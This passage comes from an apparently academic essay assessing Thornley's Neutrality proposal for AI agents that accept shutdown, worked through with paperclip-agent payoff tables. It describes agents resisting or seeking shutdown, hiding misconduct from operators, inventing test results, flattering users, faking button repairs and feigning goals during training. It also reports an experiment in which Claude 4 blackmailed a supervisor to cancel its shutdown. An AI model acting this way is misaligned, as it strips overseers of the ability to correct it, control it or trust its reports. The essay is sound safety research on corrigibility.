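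Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from such cases. The first is that surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people are willing to let the agent pursue its goals. He expects this effect to be bigger because agents are likely to be less sure of people's cooperation than of their own power. In the example, it would have to be very big. With equal scales, the agent would allow shutdown only if it expected a total of more than 9 paperclips after allowing and surviving, compared with the original 3. His expectation may also be wrong for a newly trained model, which might know a great deal about people and rather little about its own abilities.

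Surviving could even be bad news for an agent that allowed shutdown. If operators tend to stop powerful agents and leave weak ones running, an agent left running should suspect that it is weak. Operators could reduce this effect by basing shutdowns on what agents do rather than how capable they are.

Thornley's next reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance is stronger evidence of power than surviving after an all-out effort. He therefore adds a third option:

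| Option | Chance of late shutdown | Total if early | Total if late | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist with many resources | 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 10.01% | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The feeble attempt to resist shutdown is as good as the all-out effort if shutdown comes early, and better if it comes late. Neutrality and Maximality therefore rule out the all-out effort. The agent may still make the feeble attempt, and under Neutrality+ it always does, but this improves its chance of survival by only one in ten thousand.

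This reply is stronger than it first appears, because learning that a likely event happened can't change expectations very much. Suppose that, before learning whether resistance has worked, the agent expects to make two paperclips in the second timestep if it is still running. If resistance has a 90% chance of working, learning that it worked can raise this figure to at most 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2, because the agent can't make fewer than zero paperclips if resistance fails. Resisting would then score at most 2.2, compared with 4 for allowing shutdown. Resisting could score above 4 only if it had less than a 50% chance of working.

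So evidence of power can't by itself produce the gap between two and ten in Thornley's original example, where resistance works 90% of the time. There must be another factor, such as survival after *allowing* shutdown being a sign of weakness. If evidence of power is the agent's only reason to resist, the agent should mostly make attempts that are unlikely to work. This limits the danger but doesn't remove it. Raising the chance of survival by one in ten thousand would mean about one extra survival across ten thousand separate shutdowns, and a company might run far more copies of an agent than that.

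Thornley also points out that evidence of this sort matters less as an agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will respond, while resisting still takes resources. This seems right for an agent that has done the same job for a long time. The argument offers less protection early in a deployment, or after an upgrade that leaves the agent unsure what it can do.

### Making resistance expensive and visible

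People can also discourage resistance by making it use more resources or by training the agent to dislike it. Thornley proposed POST because he doubted that developers could make this aversion strong and general enough to work on its own, but a neutral agent needs much less of it.

Suppose the agent in Evidence of Power dislikes resisting shutdown as much as losing a fixed number of paperclips, however long it lives. A neutral+ agent with equal scales allows shutdown once that number exceeds 3, because the aversion counts against resisting at both lengths. An agent that maximises its expected total needs an aversion worth more than 7.8 paperclips, since it expects 9 from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. In the high-stakes version of the first example, the maximiser needs an aversion worth more than 800 paperclips and the neutral agent needs none.

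This is probably the most useful of Thornley's replies, because developers are likely to train an aversion to resisting shutdown anyway. An aversion too weak to outweigh the value of a longer life may still outweigh a modest benefit that resisting brings at one length of life. But the aversion has to cover the relevant kind of resistance. An agent that had learned to dislike disabling switches might have no aversion to persuading the operator not to press them.

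Thornley's remaining defence is that a neutral agent has no reason to hide its resistance merely to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent might have two ways of blocking a button, one open and one secret, where the secret method yields half a paperclip less at each length. The open method brings a 99% chance of immediate shutdown, and the secret one 1%. An ordinary maximiser would probably choose the secret method. A neutral agent would choose the open one because it yields more paperclips at each length, and people would probably notice and turn the agent off. This could protect against many kinds of misconduct that developers failed to foresee.

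The defence assumes that getting caught leads to shutdown and nothing else that the agent cares about. Thornley also suggests that people could promise to frustrate the interests of agents they notice resisting, for example by refusing to trade with them, which undermines this assumption. Such a promise would discourage open resistance, but it would also give the agent a reason to resist in secret. If losing trade would leave the agent with two fewer paperclips in a long life, it would be worth giving up half a paperclip at each length of life to avoid detection. An aversion to resisting does not have this drawback, because it applies whether or not anyone is watching. A penalty for getting caught is safer if it is large enough to deter resistance altogether, or if people can reliably detect secret resistance.

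### Deceiving and flattering people

The easiest way to prevent a press may be to influence the person who would press the button. Thorstad treats manipulation and deception as a separate part of corrigibility and does not discuss them. But an agent that talks its operators out of shutting it down has still prevented a press, as it would have by cutting the button's wire.

Neutrality works well against manipulation that would gain the agent only a later shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A neutral agent would not send such a threat just to avoid shutdown, because writing it would take some effort and would not improve the agent's results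 given any particular shutdown time. But if the supervisor also controlled the agent's budget, Neutrality would not forbid the agent from using the same threat to get more money for its goals.

Secrecy can bring a similar benefit. Greenblatt argued in his comments on Thornley's forum post that tricking people and hiding things from them will often be useful even when the shutdown time is fixed. His example is an agent that builds a successor to carry on its work. If people found out, they would shut the agent down, which it would not mind, but they would also fight the successor, which it would want to avoid.

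The same problem arises without a successor. Suppose a paperclip agent steals steel from another company, and hiding the theft costs it one paperclip at each length. It compares two options:

| How the agent steals | Total if early shutdown | Total if late, and it keeps the steel | Total if late, and people take back any steel they know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Secretly | 3 | 10 | 10 |

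If people never take back the steel, stealing openly is better at each length, so a neutral agent doesn't hide the theft. If people take back any steel they know was stolen, stealing openly scores 4 + 6 = 10 under Neutrality+ and stealing secretly scores 3 + 10 = 13, so the agent hides the theft. Hiding it also makes a press less likely, but this doesn't affect the agent's choice.

Thornley replied to Greenblatt that an agent that misbehaves openly and is left on has reason to think its prospects are better, because people are evidently more willing to cooperate than it thought. In the table, that would mean they were probably letting it keep the steel. Greenblatt answered that it is very unclear why people would leave an agent running in such unlikely circumstances. He also stressed that his example was a worst case, meant to show that the guarantee can fail.

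Greenblatt has the stronger argument here, at least for agents that work under close supervision. Operators often respond to a mistake by reversing a payment, rejecting a change or withdrawing a permission while leaving the system running. An agent that expects this has a reason to hide what it does. Operators could weaken that reason by always shutting the agent down when they discover serious misconduct, before they undo the damage. This policy would work only if the agent did not care what happened to its steel after shutdown.

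Greenblatt also considered a more elaborate remedy, in which people commit to leaving the agent alone in a small, random share of cases. Suppose they do this 1% of the time, and otherwise fail to shut down an openly misbehaving agent once in a thousand cases. If the agent misbehaves openly and survives, there is about a 91% chance that it is in one of the cases where they promised not to interfere, so it would have little to gain from secrecy. But people would have to keep the promise with agents that might be dangerous. Greenblatt himself objects that if developers could make agents care about such rare commitments, they could solve the safety problem more simply, by asking an agent to predict what people would want it to do in a rare case where humanity had agreed not to build AI until it had fully solved alignment.

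Deception is sometimes less work than honesty. An agent that has to report on the safety of its own work might find it quicker to invent test results than to run the tests. If it cares only about output, inventing them is better at each length, so Neutrality requires the agent to do so. The false report may also reassure an operator who would otherwise have pressed the button. This case resembles the factory built on the button, but installing more buttons would not help, because an operator who believes the report has no reason to press any of them. Developers need checks that don't rely on the agent's account, or an agent that values honesty.

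Another commenter on Thornley's post imagined a superhumanly persuasive model choosing between two ways to finish a sentence. Both would advance its goal equally, but one would also make the user more reluctant to press the button. Thornley replied that an agent satisfying POST would have no preference between the two endings, so it would choose at random and would not reliably delay shutdown. If it faced many such choices, the effects on the user would tend to cancel out.

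Exact ties are probably rare, which weakens this reply. Users who like and trust an agent tend to accept more of its suggestions and give it more access, which helps it pursue most goals. If the more persuasive ending is even slightly better for the agent's work, the agent will choose it every time. The effects on shutdown will then accumulate in one direction instead of cancelling out.

Flattery is the most ordinary example. Suppose an agent's goal is to get high ratings from its user. Flattering the user earns it 8 points over a short life and 16 over a long one, while candour earns 7 and 14. A neutral agent always flatters, because flattery earns more in both cases. It would do so even if flattery had no effect on the button, so it arguably satisfies the formal desideratum of 2015, which requires only that the agent have no incentive to prevent a press. But it plainly fails the informal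 one, under which a corrigible agent does not try to manipulate its programmers.

Thornley says that avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. One advantage of POST is that developers can train it without telling these apart, because they only need to observe how long each run lasts. But this also means that POST training doesn't teach the agent the difference. Developers still have to do that when they train the agent for its ordinary work, and ratings are a poor guide there because users may reward flattery as readily as good service.

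## Not causing the press, and not planning around good or bad news

A neutral agent has no more reason to bring shutdown forward than to put it off, so the argument that it won't block the button also implies that it won't seek a press. But this argument covers only attempts to change when shutdown happens. An agent can also gain by arranging in advance for shutdown to follow some events and not others, and Neutrality+ sometimes requires it to do so.

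### Agents that want to stop

An agent that wants its shutdown button pressed may do harm until people press it, and if it can press the button itself, it will do no work. In his 2024 forum post, Thornley treats this mainly as a loss of usefulness, since an agent that seeks shutdown still lets people turn it off.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend building such agents on purpose. They propose giving an AI the sole final goal of shutting down and placing it in an environment that prevents this until it has done something for people. For example, developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and give the AI access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI had learned to hack, it would use that skill to open the safe and turn itself off, so the goal would also act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

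One objection is that an AI that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it, which makes it unsafe if the manipulation hurts them and useless if they keep giving in. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can learn from each failure. Suppose an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off. If the next version did the same, developers could shut it down slowly, cutting its computing power until it could barely run but was not quite off, so that misbehaving would be a worse way to get shut down than doing its job.

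That may be enough for disturbing pictures, but it is less reassuring for an agent that could do serious damage before anyone reacted. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using these agents only to test a development process, then deploying agents with other goals. The deployed agents would lack the tripwire and would need some other reason not to interfere with the button.

### Seeking Shutdown is Costly

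ReSIC is the condition that resisting shutdown always has some drawback, and Thornley names a counterpart for seeking shutdown. *Seeking Shutdown is Costly* (SeSIC) holds if, for every available way of seeking shutdown, the agent has a way of not seeking it with the same possible trajectory lengths that is at least as good given each length and better given at least one. The proof for resistance also works with "seeking" in place of "resisting", so an agent that satisfies Neutrality and Maximality never seeks shutdown when SeSIC holds.

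The result matters most for an agent that expects to do badly. Goldstein and Robinson mention a suggestion from research on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, that consistently negative rewards make an agent seek shutdown. Suppose a trading agent expects to lose $2 over a short life and $10 over a long one. For $1, it can cause an alarm that makes early shutdown much more likely:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Total if early | Total if late | Expected total |
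|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 10% | −$2 | −$10 | −$9.20 |
| Cause an alarm | 90% | −$3 | −$11 | −$3.80 |

An agent that maximises its expected total causes the alarm, but a neutral agent does not, because the alarm leaves it a dollar worse off at each length.

Thornley supports SeSIC in the same way as ReSIC, by pointing to the resources that seeking shutdown uses up, and the exceptions are similar. The agent may seek shutdown at random if doing so uses no resources, and it may do so every time if it values being turned off for its own sake. Apart from such cases, and from reckless choices that merely make shutdown likely, the agent meets the requirement not to cause the press if SeSIC holds.

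### The coin and the mechanical arm

Goldstein and Robinson say that the main advantage of utility indifference over their own proposal is that it avoids manipulation. Utility indifference does keep an agent from sacrificing anything to make a press more or less likely, but Soares and colleagues found that it encourages managing the news.

In one example, an agent will receive 10 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. An agent with utility indifference values each action by its expected utility given that the button is not pressed. If it only watches, a press doesn't depend on the coin, so watching has a value of 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so building has a value of 10.

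The arm removes the bad result from the cases the agent counts, but it doesn't make heads more likely. A hospital could similarly raise its survival rate by transferring its sickest patients elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies in reverse. If a device is already set to press the button after heads, an unpressed button means tails. Leaving the device in place is then worth 0, while removing it is worth 5, so the agent removes it. People can play the same role as either device. Soares and colleagues warn that if programmers tend to shut an agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach its own button may commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointing result, so that someone will press the button.

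The language of good and bad news comes from a dispute in decision theory. Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that evidential decision theory favours acts that are good evidence about the world, while causal decision theory favours acts that improve it. Causal theorists complain that evidential decision theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make things worse. But an agent that follows causal decision theory can still have the shutdown version of this problem. Thornley points out that it arises whenever an agent judges its options by their results given each trajectory length, even if the agent never treats its own choice as evidence.

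### Why a neutral agent builds the robot

Thornley adapts the coin example to his own design. A money-making agent earns $1 in each of its first two timesteps. It will also see a coin toss. If the losing side comes up, the agent runs for a third timestep but earns nothing in it. If the winning side comes up, the agent would earn $3 in the third timestep, but there is an 80% chance that people shut it down before then.

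Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the winning side comes up. The robot cuts the chance of early shutdown in that case from 80% to 20%. (Thornley's text switches heads and tails partway through, but his payoffs are consistent.)

| Outcome | Length | Total | Probability without robot | Probability with robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing side | 3 | $2 | 50% | 50% |
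| Winning side, early shutdown | 2 | $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Winning side, later shutdown | 3 | $5 | 10% | 40% |

A life of length 2 is worth $2 with or without the robot. At length 3, the agent has to average over both outcomes of the coin flip. Without the robot, the average is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 0.6, or $2.50. With it, the average is (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) ÷ 0.9, or about $3.33. The robot is no worse at length 2 and better at length 3, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it.

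A neutral agent ignores how likely each length is but still cares which outcomes come with each length. The robot raises the average value of the long lives by moving some of the $5 outcomes into that group, without making any outcome more valuable.

The robot in this version is free. Thornley also considers one that costs $1 in the first timestep:

| Option | Given length 2 | Given length 3 | Neutrality+ score |
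|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Free robot | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Robot costing $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The agent now decides against the robot. Neutrality alone is enough to explain this, because the robot leaves the agent worse off at both lengths.

If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, a neutral+ agent still builds the robot whenever it costs less than about 42 cents. Training the agent to act as though early shutdown had a fixed 10% chance makes it more patient and raises the limit to 75 cents.

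The mechanical arm is more tempting. Suppose the agent gets nothing if shutdown comes before the coin pays out. The arm then raises the value of a long life from 5 to 10, and a neutral+ agent with equal scales would give up as much as 2.5 for it. An agent with utility indifference would give up as much as 5. Neutrality+ does better because the agent counts what it gives up at both lengths and the gain at only one, but this only reduces the incentive.

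### Whether the agent has to bind itself

Thornley's first defence is that an agent can manage the news only by binding itself, or another agent it controls, before the news arrives. Suppose the agent has no robot and the coin lands on the winning side. One timestep later, the agent can allow shutdown and get a further $1 if shutdown comes early or $4 if it comes late. Spending $1 on resisting would reduce these amounts to $0 and $3. Resisting is worse at each length, so the agent allows shutdown. Once it knows how the coin landed, resisting can no longer change the mix of good and bad luck at each length.

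Binding takes resources, and Thornley argues that people can discourage it by increasing the amount it takes. But that amount depends on the kind of agent. A physical robot may need a lot of resources to bind itself, while an agent that writes software could use almost none by scheduling a script to stop it after a bad result.

Another of Thornley's arguments weakens this defence. Some critics argue that preference gaps expose an agent to trades that leave it worse off. He replies that developers can train agents to make a plan and stick to it. Such an agent would not need a robot. Before the toss, it could plan to resist if the winning side came up, then carry out the plan even though it would by then prefer to allow shutdown. It would pay for resistance only in that case, so with equal scales the plan would be worthwhile at any cost below about 58 cents. Developers would have to train the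 agent to abandon plans of this kind but keep its others.

Sometimes people's reactions can have the same effect as the mechanical arm, so the agent doesn't have to bind anyone. Suppose a paperclip agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its operators are strict and a 10% chance that they are indulgent. Over a long life, it would make 3 paperclips under strict operators and 11 under indulgent ones. It can cause a pointless disturbance that leaves it with one fewer paperclip. Strict operators would then shut it down early 99% of the time. Otherwise the chance of early shutdown is 10%.

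| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Total if early | Average total if late | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work quietly | 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Cause a disturbance | 90% | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

If the agent causes a disturbance and is still running later, there is a 91% chance that its operators are indulgent. This raises the average number of paperclips it expects from a long life, so a neutral+ agent always causes the disturbance, even though doing so loses it a paperclip whichever kind of operators it has. An agent that maximised its expected total would work quietly, because that yields about 3.5 paperclips on average and the disturbance yields only 0.9.

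This is an exception to SeSIC, and it is more worrying than the corresponding exception for resistance because surviving a provocation is unlikely and so can be strong evidence, while surviving resistance that usually works can't be very informative. Thornley expects agents to be less certain about people's cooperation than about their own power, and he counts this as a reason not to fear resistance. But the same uncertainty gives the agent a reason to provoke people. Operators could reduce the danger by telling the agent how they will treat it and behaving consistently, so that it would learn little from provoking them.

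### Open and secret commitments

Thornley next argues that agents will usually make these commitments openly, just as he expects them to resist openly, because secrecy uses up resources and gains a neutral agent only a later shutdown. This is a good defence against robots that resist shutdown, provided people respond by turning off the agent rather than just dismantling the robot.

The defence works less well against commitments to stop after bad news, because people may not recognise them as a problem. A script that halts an agent when its results are poor looks like a safety feature. Operators might welcome it until they noticed how often the agent stopped.

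### Stopping after all but the best news

Thornley's last defence concerns agents that can make commitments secretly and with little effort. He expects such an agent to commit to shutting down immediately after any news except the very best.

For example, suppose a research agent will learn on its first day how valuable its project can be, on a scale from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely. If it carries on regardless, its long lives will be worth 5.5 on average. If it commits beforehand to stopping at once unless the value is 10, it will keep running only when the value is 10, which brings the average close to its maximum for every longer lifespan. The agent then has little to gain by also arranging to resist shutdown after the best news. Thornley adds that even if it did, it would resist only as often as the best news arrived.

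He calls the commitment to stop "fairly benign", and it is better than a commitment to resist. But it breaks the requirement not to cause the press, since the agent arranges its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues listed this behaviour, stopping after all but the best outcomes, among the faults of utility indifference. The commitment would also make the agent far less useful. In the example, the agent finishes a project worth 10 only one time in ten, so the user gets work worth 1 on average instead of 5.5.

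The behaviour is dangerous as well as wasteful if the agent can't turn itself off, because the agent then has a reason to arrange for something harmful to happen after bad news, so that people will press the button. Giving the agent its own off-switch would remove that reason, but it would also make stopping easier. Goldstein and Robinson face much the same dilemma with agents whose only goal is to shut down.

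Developers might avoid part of the problem by training the agent to count a shutdown only when people decide on it. If the agent stopped itself, its trajectory would continue with no further earnings, as it does after a crash. Stopping after bad news would then leave the bad result in the average for long lives. This would make the mechanical arm pointless, but it would not help when the agent provokes people into shutting it down.

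### Looking for a further principle

In 2024, Thornley argued that the feature of utility indifference that keeps the agent from interfering with the button also compels it to manage the news. Timestep Dominance, the early form of Neutrality, does not compel the agent to manage the news when doing so has a downside. He thought additional principles could stop agents from managing the news in those cases, and he hoped to find them.

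The 2025 paper settles them with Neutrality+, and Thornley acknowledges there that it also gives agents an incentive to manage the news. It still improves on the rule he suggested in 2024, which was to maximise the expected total among undominated options. Under that rule, the agent would build the robot at any cost below about 83 cents, roughly twice the limit under Neutrality+ with equal scales.

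Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem for utility indifference, and it might also help here. The agent would ask what it would earn if something imposed a long life on it however the coin landed, instead of what it would earn if it turned out to have a long life. In Thornley's example, the answer is $3.50 with or without the free robot, since both sides of the coin are then equally likely. A short life is worth $2 either way, so any cost would count against the robot. The same change would remove the incentive to provoke operators.

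But this would have to replace Neutrality, because Neutrality requires the agent to build the free robot, and any rule that left the agent indifferent would contradict that. Thornley's proofs do not cover such an agent, and developers would need a way to train one.

Experiments have not yet tested the problem directly. The language models in *Towards shutdownable agents* could give something up to change the odds of shutdown, but they could not make those odds depend on later news. One control in the first version of the paper came close to creating the relevant incentive, because changing the odds also improved the score at each length. The DReST-trained Qwen model favoured the change, as Neutrality requires. The Llama model was reluctant to make it, which the team describes as overgeneralising. The team has since issued a correction about the order of options, which makes that version's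 results less certain. Still, a crude habit of leaving the shutdown odds alone would protect better against news management than Neutrality would. The verdict on advance commitments therefore remains open, because it depends on how much an agent must give up to make them and on whether training teaches it Neutrality+ or something cruder.

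## Keeping the button working

A shutdown button can stop working without sabotage. Wires corrode, a software update breaks the program that detects the signal, or the system grows until a sudden halt would be dangerous. To keep the button working, the agent should therefore avoid damaging it, repair it or report the fault when something else breaks it, and stay able to halt safely. Neutrality helps with the first requirement but works against repair, because an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown also won't give anything up to restore the button.

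### What control over an agent requires

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt make these requirements more precise in *Human Control*. In their model, H is the human's request, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. S records whether the agent and its sub-agents have shut down, and S = 0 means they have. U measures how well things go for the human, with zero as neutral. Because the request and the shutdown are separate variables, the model can represent a button press that has no effect.

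They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, whatever the human would otherwise have done. Whenever that happens, the agent shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect to do worse by letting it continue.
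- **Caution:** if shutdown is imposed, the expected value of U is at least zero.

Obedience covers both not damaging the shutdown button and repairing it, since a request can't get through a broken button, whoever broke it. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form, which is violated only if the human asks for shutdown and is refused. An agent with a broken button that nobody presses meets the weaker form but not the full one. Caution, which is close to halting in good order, rules out an agent that obeys every shutdown request but has made itself so indispensable that a sensible operator would never make one.

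An agent that meets all three conditions leaves the human no worse off than neutral, on average. Another theorem in the same paper shows why a fault matters even when nobody plans to use the button. An agent is *non-obstructive* if the human would do at least as well with it as with shutdown, even after a change in the human's values and behaviour. The theorem states that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If a shutdown request would fail in any situation, one can describe a human who makes the request in that situation and loses an enormous amount as a result.

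This is a very strict standard, since no real button works with probability one. It also describes results without giving the agent a motive to produce them. Carey and Everitt suggest having the agent maximise its reward subject to the three conditions, but they acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on what the human values. Developers who could specify those values would need a button much less. Obedience is more practical because it requires only a definition of shutdown.

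### Damaging the button

An agent that cuts the button's wire to stay on is resisting shutdown. If ReSIC holds, a neutral agent won't do this, so it meets the requirement not to damage the button. ReSIC fails when the damage is useful for something else.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows that a small gain can be enough to make an agent with a related design interfere with its button. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and uses a version of Armstrong's utility indifference. At one timestep, the agent could disable its button, and Holtman varied how doing so affected production in that timestep. When disabling the button reduced production by 1%, the agent left it alone. When production stayed the same, the agent had no preference. When production rose by 1%, the agent either disabled the button or pressed it.

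A neutral agent can have a reason to weaken its shutdown button even when it isn't trying to stay on. Suppose the button has a backup battery, and the agent could use the battery to make 0.05 more paperclips at each trajectory-length. Neutrality then requires the agent to take the battery. Installing several buttons protects well against an agent that blocks one by chance, but less well here, because an agent that is short of batteries has the same reason to take one from every button.

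Holtman recommends building the system so that disabling the button would take a lot of physical resources. He also suggests a safety zone around the agent's core and its receiver, with a penalty if any object enters, though he warns that the agent may find loopholes in the zone's definition. Both measures suit a neutral agent because they make damaging the button worse for it at every trajectory length.

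### Why a neutral agent leaves a fault alone

Suppose a paperclip agent's button has broken by itself. People can still cut the power, but this is difficult, so the chance of early shutdown has fallen to 5%. Repairing the button would cost the agent 0.1 paperclips at the first timestep and raise the chance to 50%. (The figures are illustrative and are not Thornley's.)

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Total if early | Total if late | Expected total |
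|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button broken | 5% | 1 | 2 | 1.95 |
| Repair it | 50% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.40 |

Leaving the button broken is better by 0.1 at each length, so Neutrality requires the agent to leave it broken. The preference structure gives the agent an incentive not to repair the button, unless repair is one of the agent's goals.

Reporting the fault may take only a short message, but a neutral agent won't send one if it takes any effort. It may also have a reason to hide the fault. If technicians would stop the production line for an hour to mend the button, the agent would lose an hour's output by reporting the fault, at every length that includes the repair. An agent that cares only about output would then tell anyone who asked that the button was fine, even though it doesn't object to being shut down.

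Operators can remove much of this incentive. They can test the button automatically, so that they don't depend on the agent's word, and do repairs without interrupting the agent's work. They can also give the agent a maintenance budget that it can't spend on anything else. Repairing the button would then take no resources from its other work, so it would have no preference about whether to do repairs and would sometimes do them. A very small reward would be enough to make it do them every time.

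### Repair as a goal in its own right

In the 2024 forum post, Thornley expects that developers will have to train agents to value repairing the button for its own sake. That brings back the usual difficulties of training, but he argues that POST makes some of them milder. An agent that maximises the total money it makes has two motives against repair, because repair uses resources and brings shutdown closer, while a POST-agent only has the motive to save resources.

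In the example above, an agent that maximises its expected total loses 0.55 paperclips by repairing the button, 0.1 from the repair itself and 0.45 from earlier shutdown. It therefore needs a repair goal worth more than 0.55 paperclips, while a neutral agent needs one worth more than 0.1. If the second timestep were worth 1,000 paperclips instead of one, the maximiser would need a goal worth more than 450, but the neutral agent's threshold would still be 0.1. This is the best argument for Thornley's approach, because a trained goal is much more likely to be strong enough when it has so little to outweigh.

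Thornley also considers what happens if training gives the agent a slightly wrong goal. Suppose that a real repair means connecting ten wires, but the agent can fully satisfy its impulse to repair by connecting nine. The money-maximiser has a strong incentive to stop at nine, because that satisfies the impulse and leaves the button broken. If the fake repair and the real one take the same resources, the POST-agent has no incentive to choose the fake one. Thornley concludes that the POST-agent's impulse to repair is likely to generalise better.

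The argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent with no reason to fake a repair may also have no reason to do it properly. If a fake repair and a proper one are equally good at each trajectory length, the agent will sometimes fake it. The proper repair also probably takes more resources, since the agent has to connect a tenth wire. If each wire uses up 0.01 paperclips, stopping at nine leaves the agent with 0.91 or 1.91 paperclips and connecting all ten leaves it with 0.90 or 1.90, so Neutrality requires it to stop at nine.

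The neutral agent still has an important advantage over the maximiser, because it skimps on the repair only as it would on any other task that gains it no paperclips. It gains 0.01 paperclips by stopping at nine, whereas the maximiser gains 0.46, nearly all of it from keeping the button disabled. If a real repair were the easiest way to satisfy its impulse, the neutral agent would do one, while the maximiser would make an extra effort to avoid it.

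Developers therefore need to ensure that the agent's easiest way to satisfy the goal is to keep the button working. Rewarding the agent when an indicator light comes on would be a mistake if the agent could wire the light straight to a battery. A better test is to press the button and see whether the agent halts. A neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid such a drill if it counts the drill as a shutdown, but if it counts the drill as a pause in a longer life, it loses working time and has a reason to avoid the drill.

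Thornley makes a similar argument about deception during training. An agent that doesn't want a repair goal might pretend to have one already, so that developers stop training it. The money-maximiser has a strong reason to pretend, because a repair goal might lead to its early shutdown. The POST-agent's reason is fairly weak, because it would only avoid spending resources on future repairs. Developers could then try what Joe Carlsmith calls honest tests, for instance by offering the agent some computing power to use however it likes and watching what it does. To keep up the pretence, the agent would have to pass up computing power it could have used for its real goals.

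The offer has to be large enough, because the paperclips used for repairs add up. An agent that expects a hundred repairs at 0.1 paperclips each could keep 10 paperclips by pretending, so an offer of 2 paperclips might not reveal anything. Thornley says he is still uncertain about much of this part of his proposal.

Thornley phrases the goal as fixing the button when it breaks. With that wording, an agent that valued each repair at 0.2 paperclips and gave up 0.1 to make it could gain by breaking the button and repairing it. Training the agent to value having a working button at every timestep would be safer, and would also discourage damage to the button. In the earlier factory example, a neutral+ agent with equal scales would move its factory off the button if it valued a working button at more than 0.15 paperclips at each length.

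A goal of this kind can also be too strong. Holtman tested an agent that was offered extra cars to change its reward function in a way that made it less corrigible. It accepted an offer of six cars. When he added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it refused until the offer reached about 5,000 cars. But he warns that an agent with too large a penalty will divert resources into protecting itself from remote dangers such as giant meteorites. It will also be easy to blackmail, because it will give in to barely credible threats to alter its reward function. An agent that cared too much about its button would have the same faults. A neutral agent is easier to get right in this respect because a modest goal is enough to make it do the repairs.

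### Being ready to halt

A working shutdown button is of limited use if nobody dares to press it. *Human Control* gives the example of a system running an electricity network, where switching it off directly may be dangerous. Ideally, such a system would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. To do that, it has to prepare, for example by keeping its records up to date and making sure people know how to take over.

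Unlike repair, preparation changes the outcome of an early shutdown, and Neutrality+ takes that into account. Suppose preparing means the paperclip agent makes 0.1 fewer paperclips, while an early shutdown without preparation would ruin unfinished work worth 0.5. By the later date, the work will be complete. Without preparation, the agent has 0.5 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 2 if it comes late, for a Neutrality+ score of 2.5. With preparation, it has 0.9 or 1.9, for a score of 2.8, so it prepares. This result depends on the exchange rate between lengths. The agent would not prepare if developers had trained it to act as though early shutdown had less than a 20% chance.

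In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Thornley claims an advantage over the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents act as though the button will never be pressed and so don't prepare for a press. In the example, such an agent would compare 2 paperclips with 1.9 and decide not to prepare. Thornley is right that a neutral+ agent can value being prepared for an early shutdown, but the advantage doesn't extend to maintaining the button. Repairing a button changes only the chance of early shutdown, which Neutrality+ leaves out, so the agent can't value keeping an early shutdown likely.

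Even the advantage in preparation depends on when the damage occurs. The ruined paperclips count because they are part of the agent's own trajectory. A blackout that begins after the agent halts counts only if the agent cares about what happens after shutdown, and Thornley's argument about sub-agents relies on training it not to care. Developers could avoid this conflict by rewarding readiness while the agent is running, for instance by training it to value an up-to-date handover plan at every timestep. The agent would then meet the demand to halt in good order without caring about what happened afterwards.

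Holtman's final design does something similar, so Thornley's criticism applies only to the basic version. In the car factory, each petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, and each electric car is always worth 1. A fault will end electric production at the tenth timestep unless the agent gives up one car at the third timestep to prevent it. The basic agent won't give up the car, so after the press it makes electric cars until the fault occurs and then stands idle.

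Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 at any timestep when the agent could not achieve a certain minimum if it switched to its after-press goals at that moment. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car and prevents the fault. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no incentive to hasten or delay the press. Holtman also adds a sixth desideratum to the 2015 list, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour.

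Even the basic agent protects the part of its reward function that applies after a button press, as long as there is some chance of a press. Holtman thinks Soares and colleagues found no incentive to preserve shutdown behaviour partly because nothing in their model could alter the agent's utility function, so the agent had no reason to protect it. But Holtman's penalty has the same gap as Neutrality+. The penalty measures what the agent could do once it had switched to its after-press goals, so it would not detect a broken button that prevented the switch.

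A different descendant of Armstrong's idea handles some broken buttons better than either design. *Human Control* describes *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)],

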